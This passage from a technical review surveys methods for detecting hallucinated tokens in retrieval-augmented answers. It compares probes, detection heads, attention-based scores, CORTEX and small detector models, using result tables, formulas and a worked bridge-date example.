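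The classifiers transferred badly to other data. For Llama-2-7B, those trained on HalluRAG scored 50 to 53% on RAGTruth, and those trained on RAGTruth scored 50 to 55% on HalluRAG. For Mistral-7B, the corresponding ranges were 55 to 57% and 58 to 64%. Since guessing scores about 50%, most of what the Llama classifiers learned must have been specific to the dataset they were trained on.

In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained token-level probes on Mistral-7B's answers to RAGTruth questions. They labelled each token as supported, as the first token of a hallucinated span, or as a later token of one. Of the five detectors they compared, only an MLP scores each token without using later text. It detected 26% of first tokens with a precision of 0.19, and 42% of later tokens with a precision of 0.49.

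This seems to reverse the pattern for token probabilities, which work best on the first token of a span. But only 57 of the 11,914 tokens in the test set were first tokens, so flagging tokens at random would have a precision of about 0.005.

On answers that SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, wrote without a passage, the MLP had an AUROC of 0.90 for first tokens and 0.72 for later ones, so first tokens were easier to rank here too. The 0.72 is still much better than token probabilities achieved for later tokens on RAGTruth, where they were close to guessing. Hidden states may therefore still contain information about the error after the model has become confident in its wording, but the data differ too much for a firm comparison.

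The strongest evidence on grounded questions comes from *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026). *RAGognizer* introduces RAGognize, a dataset built from facts that appeared on Wikipedia after 23 May 2024. Four Llama and Mistral models wrote 18,492 answers to an equal mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the hallucinated tokens. One person checked 100 of the answers and mostly agreed with Gemini on which contained a hallucination, but did not check the token boundaries.

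Their detector is an MLP attached to the middle layer of a language model, an arrangement known as a detection head. They trained it together with LoRA adapters on a combined loss:

L = L_text + λ L_detect

L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and L_detect is the loss for predicting each token's hallucination label. With λ = 1, the two losses have equal weight. The detection loss also changes the layers below the head, so the model learns hidden states that keep supported and hallucinated tokens further apart. In Llama-2-7B, the AUROC for separating them at the middle layer rose from 0.79 to 0.90.

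For the main comparison, Ridder and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as the model with the head. It read answers that other models had written, one token at a time. They also tested a probe by Obeso and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives AUROC over all answer tokens:

| Detector | RAGTruth questions | RAGognize | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Probe by Obeso and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
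| Detection head trained on RAGognize | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The head scored 0.90 on RAGTruth without seeing any RAGTruth answers in training, so a detector of this kind can transfer to another set of grounded questions. Such detectors don't always transfer well, though. On HDM-Bench, another benchmark of grounded answers, the head scored 0.77 and barely beat a probe trained on facts about the world. The head transferred better than the HalluRAG classifiers, but the reason is unclear because it differed from them in several ways at once, with more varied questions, token-level labels, a newer model and joint training.

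As with CORTEX, a high AUROC still leaves many false alarms. Under the same bell-curve model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 that catches about 70% of hallucinated tokens would also flag 10% of supported ones.

Joint training also made the models hallucinate less, with no intervention during generation. For Llama-2-7B, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 43.0% to 15.5% on answerable questions and from 70.9% to 11.1% on unanswerable ones. More frequent refusals do not explain the drop on answerable questions, because the published refusal and accuracy figures imply that the model refused about 10% of them before joint training and 4% afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers, by contrast, raised the hallucination rate on answerable questions to 60.9%.

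The gain was smaller for Qwen3-4B, a newer model that hallucinated less to begin with. Its hallucination rate fell from 8.3% to 5.5% on answerable questions and from 2.9% to 1.7% on unanswerable ones. Qwen3-4B declined to answer most of the unanswerable questions, so most of its remaining hallucinations were on answerable ones.

### Support, or something that goes with it

A probe can learn any feature that separates the labelled tokens, even one unrelated to whether the passage supports them. One such feature may be whether the question is answerable, which could explain much of the HalluRAG classifiers' success on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for detecting hallucinations in grounded answers, tests this more directly on SQuAD 2.0. A pooling probe on Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.88 at recognising answerable questions, but only 0.75 at recognising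 hallucinated answers. The 0.93 on RAGognize, which also mixes both kinds of question, may therefore overstate how well the detection head works on the answerable ones.

Another candidate is novelty, since hallucinated text tends to contain words that the source does not. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the last sentence of a summary or story. A language model had written both the supported and the hallucinated sentences. On news summaries, the probe on Gemma-2-9B had an F1 of up to 0.99.

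The researchers then ran the probe over a million passages of unrelated text. The passages with the lowest hallucination scores consistently contained repeated phrases. The researchers also pushed the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B along the probe's weight vector as the model began to write a summary. A strong push towards "hallucinated" gave a hallucination rate of 86% and a repetition rate below 5%. A strong push the other way gave a hallucination rate of 35% but a repetition rate of 84%.

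So the probe's weights at least partly track the difference between new and repeated text. A detector of new text would miss errors like the one in the ultrasound answer, and it might flag a harmless paraphrase.

Novelty doesn't fully explain the probe's results. O'Neill and colleagues also tested it on stories whose last sentence contradicts an earlier fact, such as a bald character going for a haircut. On these stories, the probe's F1 was 0.75, compared with 0.66 for a measure of word overlap.

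A third possibility is that a probe compares the answer with the model's memory instead of the passage. Ridder and colleagues tested this with passages that either agreed with or contradicted what models had probably learned in training. For whole answers, the AUROC of the probe by Obeso and colleagues fell from 0.97 with agreeing passages to 0.85 with contradicting ones. The detection head trained on grounded answers fell only from 0.96 to 0.94. Labels based on the passage thus seem to make a detector depend less on memory.

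The cleanest test would keep the answer fixed and change the passage. If the Aldern Bridge passage said 1934, a probe that detects whether the passage supports the answer should stop flagging "1934". CH-Wang and colleagues did something close to this for dialogue and restaurant descriptions, where they created errors by altering the source and leaving the human-written reply unchanged. The replies with and without errors came from the same collection, so a probe could not identify the errors from the wording of the replies alone.

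Probes trained only on the model's natural errors detected these cases with F1 scores of 0.90 for dialogue and 0.94 for restaurants. Flagging everything would have scored 0.67. This is good evidence that the probes responded to whether the reply matched the source, at least when the source was a sentence or a short list.

The probe trained on natural errors had an F1 of only 0.17 on news summaries whose errors came from editing. The two sets of summaries had different labelling rules, which may explain part of the failure. Still, a probe that reliably detected lack of support should not miss so many errors in a new set of summaries.

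CH-Wang and colleagues leave open whether a consistent hallucination signal exists. Later evidence suggests that probes are sensitive to the passage but also pick up cues that happen to accompany errors in the training data. Furumai and colleagues try to detect more directly whether the passage supports each token by measuring how strongly the passage influences it.

### When the hidden states are out of reach

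Providers of closed models generally do not let customers see hidden states, so customers cannot attach a probe to such a model or train a detection head inside it, though the provider could. Customers can instead feed the passage and the answer into an open model, which O'Neill and colleagues call an observer, and apply a probe to its hidden states. The observer can work live if it processes each token as it arrives, but it also has to read the passage, and running it takes far more compute than adding a probe to a model that is already running.

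Probes seem to lose little accuracy when they read the hidden states of an observer, a model that didn't write the answer. The Llama-2-7B probes of CH-Wang and colleagues detected errors by Llama-2-13B about as well as that model's own probes did. The best Qwen3-4B probe in *SIRIN* had an AUROC of 0.88 for whole answers to RAGTruth questions, and Qwen3-4B had written none of those answers.

Gupta and Buscaldi argue that an observer model can detect hallucinations better than the model that wrote the answer, even if the observer is smaller. They used SmolLM2 to find the first tokens of Mistral-7B's hallucinations. The best detector on SmolLM2's states had an AP of 0.24, and the best on Mistral's own states had 0.22, but both used text that came after the token. The MLP was the only detector that could run while the answer was being written, and it did better on Mistral's states (0.17) than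 on SmolLM2's (0.13). All of these figures come from one training run and the same 57 tokens, so neither difference is strong evidence.

If a different model's hidden states reveal the same errors, the signal that probes detect need not be knowledge held only by the model that wrote the answer. The hidden states of any model that has read both the passage and the answer may reflect a mismatch between them. This affects how to interpret the result from CH-Wang and colleagues, who asked in their title whether models know that they are hallucinating and answered yes.

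## Measuring how much the passage influenced each token

A probe has to learn to recognize unsupported tokens from labelled examples, and it may learn something else instead. Another group of detectors assumes that a supported token should depend on the passage. These detectors compare a model's behaviour with and without the passage, or measure how much the model uses the passage as it writes.

The bridge answer shows two weaknesses in this idea. First, "1934" is wrong even though it probably depends heavily on the passage, since the model would have little reason to choose the 1930s without it. Second, removing the passage may have little effect on a correct word. If the answer mentions Holt again, the model can copy the name from its own first sentence, so the passage influences the second "Holt" only indirectly, through the first one.

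### Token probabilities with and without the passage

The simplest comparison uses the probability of each token. In REFIND, Lee and Yu divide two log-probabilities:

R_i = log p(token i | documents, question, tokens 1 to i−1) / log p(token i | question, tokens 1 to i−1)

They flag a token if R_i reaches a threshold, and tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4. They describe a high ratio as a sign of strong influence, but log-probabilities are negative, so when the documents make a token much more likely, the numerator moves towards 0 and the ratio is small. The ratio is high when the documents make no difference or make the token less likely.

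With invented probabilities, the bridge answer might give these ratios. The last row assumes that the answer later repeats the designer's name.

| Token | Probability with passage | Probability without | Ratio | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "was" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.49 | Supported |
| "Mira" | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Supported |
| "34" in "1934" | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.17 | Hallucinated |
| "six" | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.87 | Hallucinated |
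| "years" | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | Hallucinated |
| "Holt", repeated | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.79 | Supported |

A threshold of 0.2 catches the invented building time, including "years", which had so little uncertainty that an entropy-based detector would miss it. But the threshold misses the wrong year and falsely flags "was" and the second "Holt". The ratio is also unstable for very predictable words. If a harmless word's probability falls from 0.999 to 0.99 when the passage is added, its ratio is 10.

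The ratio should work best when the model's memory conflicts with the passage. In the earlier tax example, the model might give the outdated "20%" a probability of 0.9 without the new guide and 0.5 with it. The 0.5 alone would indicate only moderate doubt, while the ratio is 6.6.

Lee and Yu tested REFIND on nine languages from Mu-SHROOM, using five retrieved Wikipedia documents per question. The mean intersection over union between its marks and the annotators' was 0.36. FAVA, a model that rewrites an answer using retrieved documents, reached 0.28 when the words it changed were counted as its marks, and a multilingual token classifier reached 0.03. But the models that wrote the answers did so without being given documents, so they could not have misread the documents or been indirectly influenced by them. The test therefore does not measure the effect of either weakness described above.

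Like other scores based on token probabilities, REFIND can score each token as the model generates it, without a one-step delay. But it requires running the model a second time without the documents, which Lee and Yu acknowledge could be a problem where answers have to be fast.

### Where the model's attention goes

Attention weights are available without a second run. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own set of weights. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compare the weight a head gives to the N tokens of the context with the weight it gives to the t − 1 answer tokens written so far:

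A(context) = (1/N) Σ (weights on context tokens)

A(new) = (1/(t−1)) Σ (weights on earlier answer tokens)

lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

Suppose the context has 40 tokens and gets 60% of a head's attention, and 10 answer tokens share the other 40%. The average attention per token is 0.015 for the context and 0.04 for the answer, so the ratio is 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.04) = 0.27. If the context had 400 tokens and got the same 60%, the ratio would be 0.04, so a classifier trained on short passages could misjudge answers about long ones. The context may also include more than the passage. *LEMON*, which describes the same features, counts every token of the prompt, so attention to the question or the instructions also raises the ratio.

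Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, and therefore 1,024 ratios per token. Chuang and colleagues average each ratio over a stretch of text and feed the averages into a linear classifier. For their test, Llama-2-7B answered 2,655 Natural Questions queries and summarised 1,000 news articles, and GPT-4o marked the hallucinated spans. They tried the classifier on complete spans with known boundaries, and on windows of eight tokens, which counted as hallucinated if they contained any hallucinated text. Only the windows resemble live use, since nobody knows in advance where an error will begin and end. The table gives AUROC on question answering, next to a classifier that reads hidden states from layer 28:

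| Detector | Text scored | Trained on questions | Trained on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | Known spans | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Hidden states | Known spans | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Lookback ratios | Eight-token windows | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Hidden states | Eight-token windows | 0.97 | 0.59 |

Chuang and colleagues emphasise that lookback ratios transfer better between tasks. The ratios do transfer better when tested on windows, but 0.66 is still poor. The 0.97 for hidden states is odd, because windows with mixed content should be harder to classify than clean spans. If windows from one answer ended up in both the training and the test data, the classifier could have scored well by matching windows to answers it was trained on instead of detecting errors.

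A low lookback ratio doesn't always point to a hallucination. For some heads, the classifier learned to treat more attention to the answer so far as a sign that the text is correct. Chuang and colleagues suggest that these heads keep the answer consistent with itself. When they trained on questions and tested on summaries, the 100 heads with the strongest positive weights had an AUROC of 0.75, the 100 with the strongest negative weights 0.74, and all heads together 0.85. A detector that treated attention to the passage as good and attention to the answer as bad would lose part of the signal, presumably including the signal for a correctly repeated "Holt".

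An attention head computes its weights before the decoding rule picks a token, so at the step that produces the year, the weights are identical whether the model goes on to write "1932" or "1934". As with hidden states, the choice of year affects the weights only at the next step. Chuang and colleagues give this as the reason their method has to judge stretches of several tokens.

The bigger difficulty is that a model can attend to the right sentence and still get the answer wrong. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) took RAGTruth answers in which Llama-2-7B had hallucinated and divided the source texts into chunks. They then asked GPT-4o whether the chunk that got the most attention contained the information that exposed the error. It did in 77.5% of cases. In the bridge example, this would mean the model was attending to "opened in 1932" when it wrote "1934". GPT-4o may have misjudged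 some cases, but the share is high enough to rule out inattention as the usual explanation.

### Use of the passage and use of memory

Because of this result, Sun and colleagues don't measure attention alone. Their external context score also measures whether the information a head attended to is still present in the model's final state. For each head, they take the 10% of passage tokens with the most attention and average the last-layer hidden states of those tokens into a vector e. The score for answer token i is the cosine similarity between e and the token's own last-layer state x_i:

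E_i = (e · x_i) / (‖e‖ ‖x_i‖)

A second score is meant to capture what the model adds from memory. Earlier research suggests that feed-forward networks store much of a model's knowledge. Sun and colleagues use the model's output layer to convert the hidden states just before and just after a feed-forward step into probabilities over the vocabulary. The parametric knowledge score P_i is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and grows as they differ. If a feed-forward step moved most of the probability from "1932" to "1934", the score would be high.

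The token's hallucination score combines the two, summed over selected layers and heads:

H_i = α Σ P_i − β Σ E_i

Sun and colleagues choose the layers and heads whose scores correlate most with hallucination. For Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth, this left a single head and ten feed-forward layers. They tested the method on whole answers from all three RAGTruth tasks by averaging the token scores over each answer:

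| Model | AUROC, memory score only | AUROC, passage score only | AUROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Most of the signal comes from the passage score, and adding the memory score raises the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02. One reason may be that the memory score counts any change that feed-forward steps make to the predicted word, including a correct one. These steps also do more than recall facts.

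To check that these components matter, Sun and colleagues disrupted them while the model processed correct answers. They put random noise in place of the attention scores of 32 heads that tend to copy text. Separately, they multiplied the output of the five most relevant feed-forward steps by ten. Both changes lowered the probability of the correct answers much more than the same changes to neighbouring components did, so correct answers depend on these components. The experiment doesn't show that faults in these components cause ordinary hallucinations, because no natural error involves random attention or a tenfold increase.

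H_i can be computed during generation, as Sun and colleagues do in a related method for reducing hallucinations. They never compared it with token labels, so how well it locates errors is unknown. It may be especially likely to miss an error that is close to the correct answer. For example, "1934" and "1932" are years from the same decade, and if their last-layer states are similar, the passage score for the wrong year will be high.

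*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) keeps this structure but replaces both measurements with a probe's estimates of semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among possible answers. The change is meant to make the score less sensitive to harmless differences in wording. The memory score becomes the change in estimated semantic entropy across a feed-forward step. The passage score becomes the gap, in standard deviations, between the current token's estimate and those of the passage tokens it attends to. In six comparisons on RAGTruth and HalluRAG, the AUROC for whole answers changed by between −0.001 and +0.025, which is at most a small improvement given the extra training the probe requires.

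### Sparse features

Hidden states mix many kinds of information, so it is hard to tell what a probe is detecting. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts a hidden state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one token. Single features often match a recognisable concept. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) uses such features to build a detector called RAGLens.

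RAGLens takes the highest value z of each feature anywhere in the answer and keeps the 1,000 features that carry the most information about the hallucination label. It then adds up a separately learned curve f_j for each one:

log-odds of a hallucination = β_0 + Σ_j f_j(max_t z_{t,j})

On whole RAGTruth answers, RAGLens had an AUROC of 0.84 for Llama-2-7B and 0.90 for Llama-2-13B, compared with 0.75 and 0.82 for the better version of ReDeEP. When tested only on questions, the Llama-2-7B detector scored 0.88 when trained on questions, 0.83 when trained on summaries and 0.66 when trained on business descriptions. RAGLens reads the model's states only with the passage present, so it is a kind of probe. However, Xiong and colleagues found that altering the passage changed the activation of its features.

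The features also show that some warning signs come early and others late. One feature in Llama-3.1-8B is active before unsupported numbers and times. If the source gives no age, the feature is active at "of" in "at the age of", before the model has written any number. When the researchers forced the feature to a high value at that point, the model continued with "an unspecified age", and when they suppressed it, the model invented an age. The feature therefore seems to reflect missing information, and too little activation, rather than too much, led to the hallucination.

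A feature in Llama-2-13B that tracks invented opening hours usually activates only once the model is writing them. In the bridge answer, a feature of the first kind might give a warning at "after", before the invented "six years". It might not help with the date, because the passage contains a year.

As published, RAGLens needs the finished answer to find each feature's highest value. A live version could use the highest value so far, but one false alarm would then raise the score of every later token. Using only the feature values at the current token avoids this. Furumai and colleagues adapted RAGLens to work at token level when they compared it with CORTEX.

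### Comparing hidden states with and without the passage

CORTEX applies the with-and-without comparison to hidden states. An open observer model reads the finished answer twice, once after the question and the passage and once after the question alone. For each answer token, Furumai and colleagues subtract one last-layer hidden state from the other:

Δh_i = h_i(with passage) − h_i(without passage)

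REFIND reduces the passage's influence to a single number, but Δh_i is a vector with thousands of entries, so it can record how the passage changed the state as well as how much. The state at "1934" may change a great deal when "1932" is also in the model's input, and a classifier could learn that this kind of change accompanies a contradiction. Furumai and colleagues, however, expected hallucinated tokens to show weaker or less coherent changes, which fits "six years" better than "1934".

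A second vector deals with indirect influence. It starts from the average change at earlier answer tokens, weighted by the attention α_ij that token i pays to each of them, and subtracts this average from the token's own change:

c_i = Δh_i − Σ_{j<i} α_ij Δh_j

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. The passage changes the hidden state by (2.0, −1.0) at the first "Holt" but by only (0.1, 0.2) at the second. If 60% of the attention from the second "Holt" goes to the first, and the other answer tokens contribute nothing, the weighted average is (1.2, −0.6) and c is (−1.1, 0.8). At "years", the token's own change and the change at "six" are both small, so c is small. The classifier can now distinguish the repeated name from the invented detail, although Δh is small for both. However, c would probably also be large for a repeated "1934", because the passage influenced the first "1934" as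 well.

The classifier is a small neural network that takes Δh_i and c_i and returns a raw score s_i between 0 and 1. Its first step is linear, so it could compute the weighted average from these two vectors, or compute the residual if it were given Δh_i and the average instead. The classifier therefore benefits from the information about earlier tokens, not from the subtraction itself.

The last step is to smooth the raw scores, because they can jump from one token to the next while annotators mark unbroken spans. Furumai and colleagues treat the true labels as a hidden sequence in which each token has the same label as its neighbour with probability p, called the persistence. They then use the forward–backward algorithm to compute the probability that each token is hallucinated, given this assumption and every raw score in the answer.

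The RAGTruth experiments used only the dataset's question-answering part, with 4,530 answers for training, 504 for validation and 900 for testing. The table gives token-level results with Qwen3-8B as the reading model. The smoothed rows use a persistence of 0.995.

| Detector | RAGTruth AP | RAGTruth AUROC | HalluRAG AP | HalluRAG AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 0.050 | 0.469 | 0.266 | 0.493 |
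| LLM-Check | 0.095 | 0.648 | 0.287 | 0.534 |
| ICR Probe | 0.246 | 0.507 | 0.313 | 0.511 |
| SAPLMA | 0.418 | 0.882 | 0.658 | 0.813 |
| RAGLens | 0.458 | 0.908 | 0.638 | 0.764 |
| CORTEX, unsmoothed | 0.534 | 0.916 | 0.725 | 0.830 |
| SAPLMA, smoothed | 0.509 | 0.917 | 0.712 | 0.838 |
| RAGLens, smoothed | 0.506 | 0.929 | 0.770 | 0.815 |
| CORTEX, smoothed | 0.594 | 0.937 | 0.750 | 0.843 |

SAPLMA is an ordinary probe on hidden states. LLM-Check uses summary statistics of the attention and hidden states, and ICR Probe measures how much the attention and feed-forward steps each contribute to a token's state. Furumai and colleagues had to adapt methods designed for whole answers, which may put those methods at a disadvantage.

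The main comparison exaggerates CORTEX's lead because it compares smoothed CORTEX with unsmoothed methods. When SAPLMA and RAGLens are also smoothed, in an appendix, CORTEX still has the highest AP on RAGTruth with all three reading models, but its lead over RAGLens with Mistral-7B shrinks to 0.02. Smoothed RAGLens has a slightly higher AUROC than CORTEX with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On HalluRAG, smoothed RAGLens has a higher AP than CORTEX with Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B.

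Furumai and colleagues also measured what each part of CORTEX adds on RAGTruth, again with Qwen3-8B:

| Version | AP | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Δh only | 0.473 | 0.907 |
| Δh and c | 0.534 | 0.916 |
| Δh and c, smoothed | 0.594 | 0.937 |

The version with an AP of 0.473 is best compared with SAPLMA, which scores 0.418, because both feed a hidden-state vector into the same type of classifier. On this evidence, comparing the states with and without the passage adds about 0.05, somewhat less than c or the smoothing adds. Part of the gain from c could come simply from giving the classifier information about earlier tokens, which the attention-pooling probes of CH-Wang and colleagues also do. An ordinary probe with an attention-weighted average of earlier hidden states would be a useful control, but the ablation does not include one.

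Sun and colleagues published a token-level score for RAG in October 2024, although they tested it only on whole answers. In February 2025, Lee and Yu used retrieved documents to flag individual tokens and tested the flags against human span labels. This earlier work makes it hard to defend Furumai and colleagues' claim that CORTEX is, to the best of their knowledge, the first token-level hallucination detector designed specifically for RAG. The more original part of CORTEX is its use of the difference between hidden states computed with and without the passage, which neither earlier method uses.

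### Why the published smoothing cannot run live

CORTEX could compute its raw scores while the model is answering, because Δh_i and c_i depend only on the prompt and the answer up to token i. Furumai and colleagues, however, computed them from finished answers. The smoothing step also uses later scores to revise earlier ones.

Suppose three tokens have raw scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the persistence is 0.9, and either label is equally likely at the start. Let F be the combined weight of all label sequences up to a token that end in a given label. For the first token, F is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for "hallucinated" and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for "supported". For the second token:

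F(hallucinated) = 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.104

F(supported) = 0.2 × (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.074

From the text so far, the second token's score is 0.104 / (0.104 + 0.074), or about 0.58. The third token then adds a backward weight B for each label the second token might have:

B(hallucinated) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

B(supported) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

Multiplying F by B gives 0.0853 and 0.0133, so the second token's score rises to about 0.86. The first token's score rises from 0.20 to 0.60. With an alarm threshold of 0.7, the published method flags the second token, but a live system would already have shown that token to the user.

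A forward-only version would leave out B. This is an inference from the formulas, as Furumai and colleagues did not test one. It needs only the previous smoothed score f_{i−1} and the new raw score:

a_i = p f_{i−1} + (1 − p)(1 − f_{i−1})

f_i = s_i a_i / (s_i a_i + (1 − s_i)(1 − a_i))

With a persistence of 0.5, f_i equals the raw score, so a forward-only version should do at least as well as unsmoothed CORTEX on the data used to tune the persistence. Its AP on RAGTruth questions would probably be between 0.534 and 0.594. A system could also briefly delay each token until it has scored the next one or two, which would recover some of the benefit of using later tokens.

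The persistence of 0.993 that Furumai and colleagues chose for token-level detection would be a poor choice for live use. It implies an average run of about 143 tokens with the same label, far longer than a typical hallucinated span. Suppose supported tokens have raw scores of 0.1 and hallucinated ones 0.8. After a long supported stretch, the forward-only score would rise above 0.5 only at the fourth hallucinated token. With the persistence of 0.93 that they used for whole-answer detection, it would do so at the second.

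High persistence can also hide a short error that scored high before smoothing. If "19" and "34" both score 0.8 and all their neighbours score 0.1, the published smoothing with a persistence of 0.993 reduces both to about 0.001. They still rank above their neighbours, but no sensible threshold would flag them. AP counts tokens, so long spans dominate it, and it could improve even if smoothing hid many wrong dates and numbers. Furumai and colleagues also mention that smoothing can merge separate errors into one long span that includes supported text.

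### What a second run would cost

Running CORTEX while the model generates its answer would require the states without the passage at each step. No published test measures the overhead, so what follows is an estimate. The system would keep two copies of the conversation, one with the passage and one without, and add each new token to both.

For a 950-token passage, a 50-token question and a 130-token answer, the model normally processes 1,130 tokens. The second copy repeats the question and the answer, which adds 180 tokens, or 16%. But most of the extra work falls in the slow phase, when the model writes the answer one token at a time and would now process two tokens per step.

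A graphics processor can handle both copies together. With few users, most of each step is spent reading the model's weights from memory, and one read can serve both copies, so the answer should take much less than twice as long. On a busy server, the second copy uses capacity that could have served another user. If the answering model is closed, a separate open model has to process both copies, which total 1,310 tokens in this example. REFIND needs a similar amount of computation, while lookback ratios, ReDeEP and RAGLens need only the run with the passage.

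## Separate detector models that read the growing answer

CORTEX uses the hidden states of a general language model. A simpler approach is to train a second, usually much smaller model specifically to detect hallucinations. This detector reads the passage, question and answer as text and gives each answer token a hallucination score. It needs only the text the generator produces, not its hidden states, so it also works with closed models.

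### Detectors for finished answers

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) starts from ModernBERT, an encoder that reads text in both directions. The passage, the question and the answer form one input of up to 4,096 tokens. A classification layer turns the encoder's vector for each answer token into a probability of hallucination. Kovács and Recski trained the model on RAGTruth and computed the loss only on answer tokens. Neighbouring tokens with a probability above 0.5 form one hallucinated span.

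The table gives F1 on RAGTruth. The span scores count overlapping characters.

| Detector | Parameters | Whole answers, questions only | Spans, questions only | Spans, all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, base | 150 million | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| LettuceDetect, large | 396 million | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned by Niu and colleagues | 13 billion | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
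| RAG-HAT | 8 billion | 0.75 | – | – |

The large version slightly outperforms a fine-tuned language model about 30 times its size. It can check 30 to 60 answers per second on one graphics processor because it scores all the tokens of an answer at once. Its best-known result is a whole-answer F1 of 0.79 over all three tasks. The business descriptions raise that score a lot, because most answers there contain a hallucination and the detector scores 0.89 on them. In question answering, about a third of the answers it flags contain no marked error.

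In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) trained newer detectors on data that also included program code, software tool output and structured documents. For the new material, they used a language model to insert small errors into correct answers, so the exact position of each error was known. The best detector, based on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, writes a list of the unsupported phrases it finds. It raised the whole-answer F1 on RAGTruth to 0.82, but its span F1 there was 0.57, between the scores of the two 2025 encoders. The clearest gain was on code, where span F1 rose from 0.17 with the large 2025 model to 0.60 with the new one.

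Qwen3.5 reads from left to right, but the detector lists the phrases only after it has read the whole answer. It is therefore a post-hoc detector, as Kovács and colleagues present it.

Min and colleagues trained detectors called TokenHD, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on solutions to math problems, which have no passage to check against. Four language models marked the errors, and the researchers used a weighted average of those marks as training labels. On flawed solutions to a standard set of problems, the smallest detector had a token-level F1 of 0.64 and the largest 0.65. On programming problems, the largest scored only 0.41 to 0.49 until the researchers added code to its training data, which raised its score to at least 0.70. Min and colleagues designed TokenHD mainly for finished text, but it might also work while an answer is being generated, because the underlying Qwen3 models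 read from left to right.

### Reading in both directions or only forwards

Suppose the bridge answer so far is "It was designed by Mira Holt and opened in 1934". An encoder computes its vector for "in" partly from "1934", so the score for "in" can change when "1934" is added, and again when "after six years of work" is added. In a left-to-right model, later words can't change that score.

With invented scores, the two kinds of detector might compare like this:

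| Answer read up to | Two-directional, "in" | Two-directional, "1934" | Left-to-right, "in" | Left-to-right, "1934" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0.20 | – | 0.10 | – |
| "1934" | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| The end | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Suppose the annotator marked "in 1934" as hallucinated and the threshold is 0.5. When tested on the finished answer, the two-directional detector flags both tokens. In live use, it would have scored "in" at 0.20 when that word appeared and not flagged it. The left-to-right detector flags only "1934" in both cases, so its result on finished answers also holds in live use.

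The invented 0.65 for "1934" reflects a second problem. Every answer in the encoder's training data was complete, so a text that breaks off after "1934" is unlike any of them. The encoder may have learned to use the rest of the sentence as evidence, which is missing here.

Researchers could train an encoder on partial answers, but a 130-token answer would then become 130 separate training inputs. A left-to-right model can train on all 130 prefixes in one pass over the full answer, because its vector at each token depends only on the text up to and including that token.

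An encoder also wastes computation on a growing answer. Each new token can change the vectors of all the others, including those in the passage, so the encoder has to process the whole input again. For the earlier example of a 950-token passage, a 50-token question and a 130-token answer, it would process 138,515 tokens in total, while a left-to-right model that stores its earlier results would process 1,130. The difference in time is smaller because a graphics processor handles the tokens of one input in parallel.

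Left-to-right reading is not enough by itself, though. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to judge whether a source supports a complete text, usually a summary. They then trained it further on cut-off summaries. They count a prefix as supported if some sensible continuation would produce a supported text, which is the stricter form of prefix label described earlier.

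The test labels came from the summaries in RAGTruth. A prefix that ended before the first marked span counted as supported, and one that reached the end of the span counted as unsupported. The test excluded prefixes that stopped inside the span because the annotations don't determine their label, so it omits the hardest cases for a live detector.

The extra training raised F1 on these prefixes from 0.28 to 0.48, and from 0.05 to 0.27 when the prefix covered less than about a third of its sentence. Both versions read from left to right, but the one without the extra training had learned to make a prediction only at the end of a complete text. Some of the gain probably came from having more training data of any kind, because the version with the extra training also did better on complete sentences.

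### How the two designs compare on growing answers

Beccard (2026), in *Real-time Prevention of Factual Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a diploma thesis at TU Wien, compared both designs under live conditions. Beccard trained a left-to-right detector with 68 million parameters on RAGTruth and ran it against two encoders. One was the base version of LettuceDetect. The other was TinyLettuce, a small encoder that nearly matches it on finished answers, with an F1 of 0.750 against 0.761 according to KR Labs' *TinyLettuce (Ettin-68M)*. The *LettucePrevent* article gives the live results:

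| Detector | Parameters | Reading direction | F1 on hallucinated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettucePrevent | 68 million | Left to right | 0.389 |
| LettuceDetect, base | 150 million | Both | 0.356 |
| TinyLettuce | 68 million | Both | 0.286 |

The fairest comparison is between the two small models, because both come from Ettin, a family that pairs encoders with left-to-right models of the same size, trained on the same data. The left-to-right model scored 0.10 higher than TinyLettuce, the encoder. Reading direction may not explain the whole gap, because TinyLettuce's later training also included synthetic examples.

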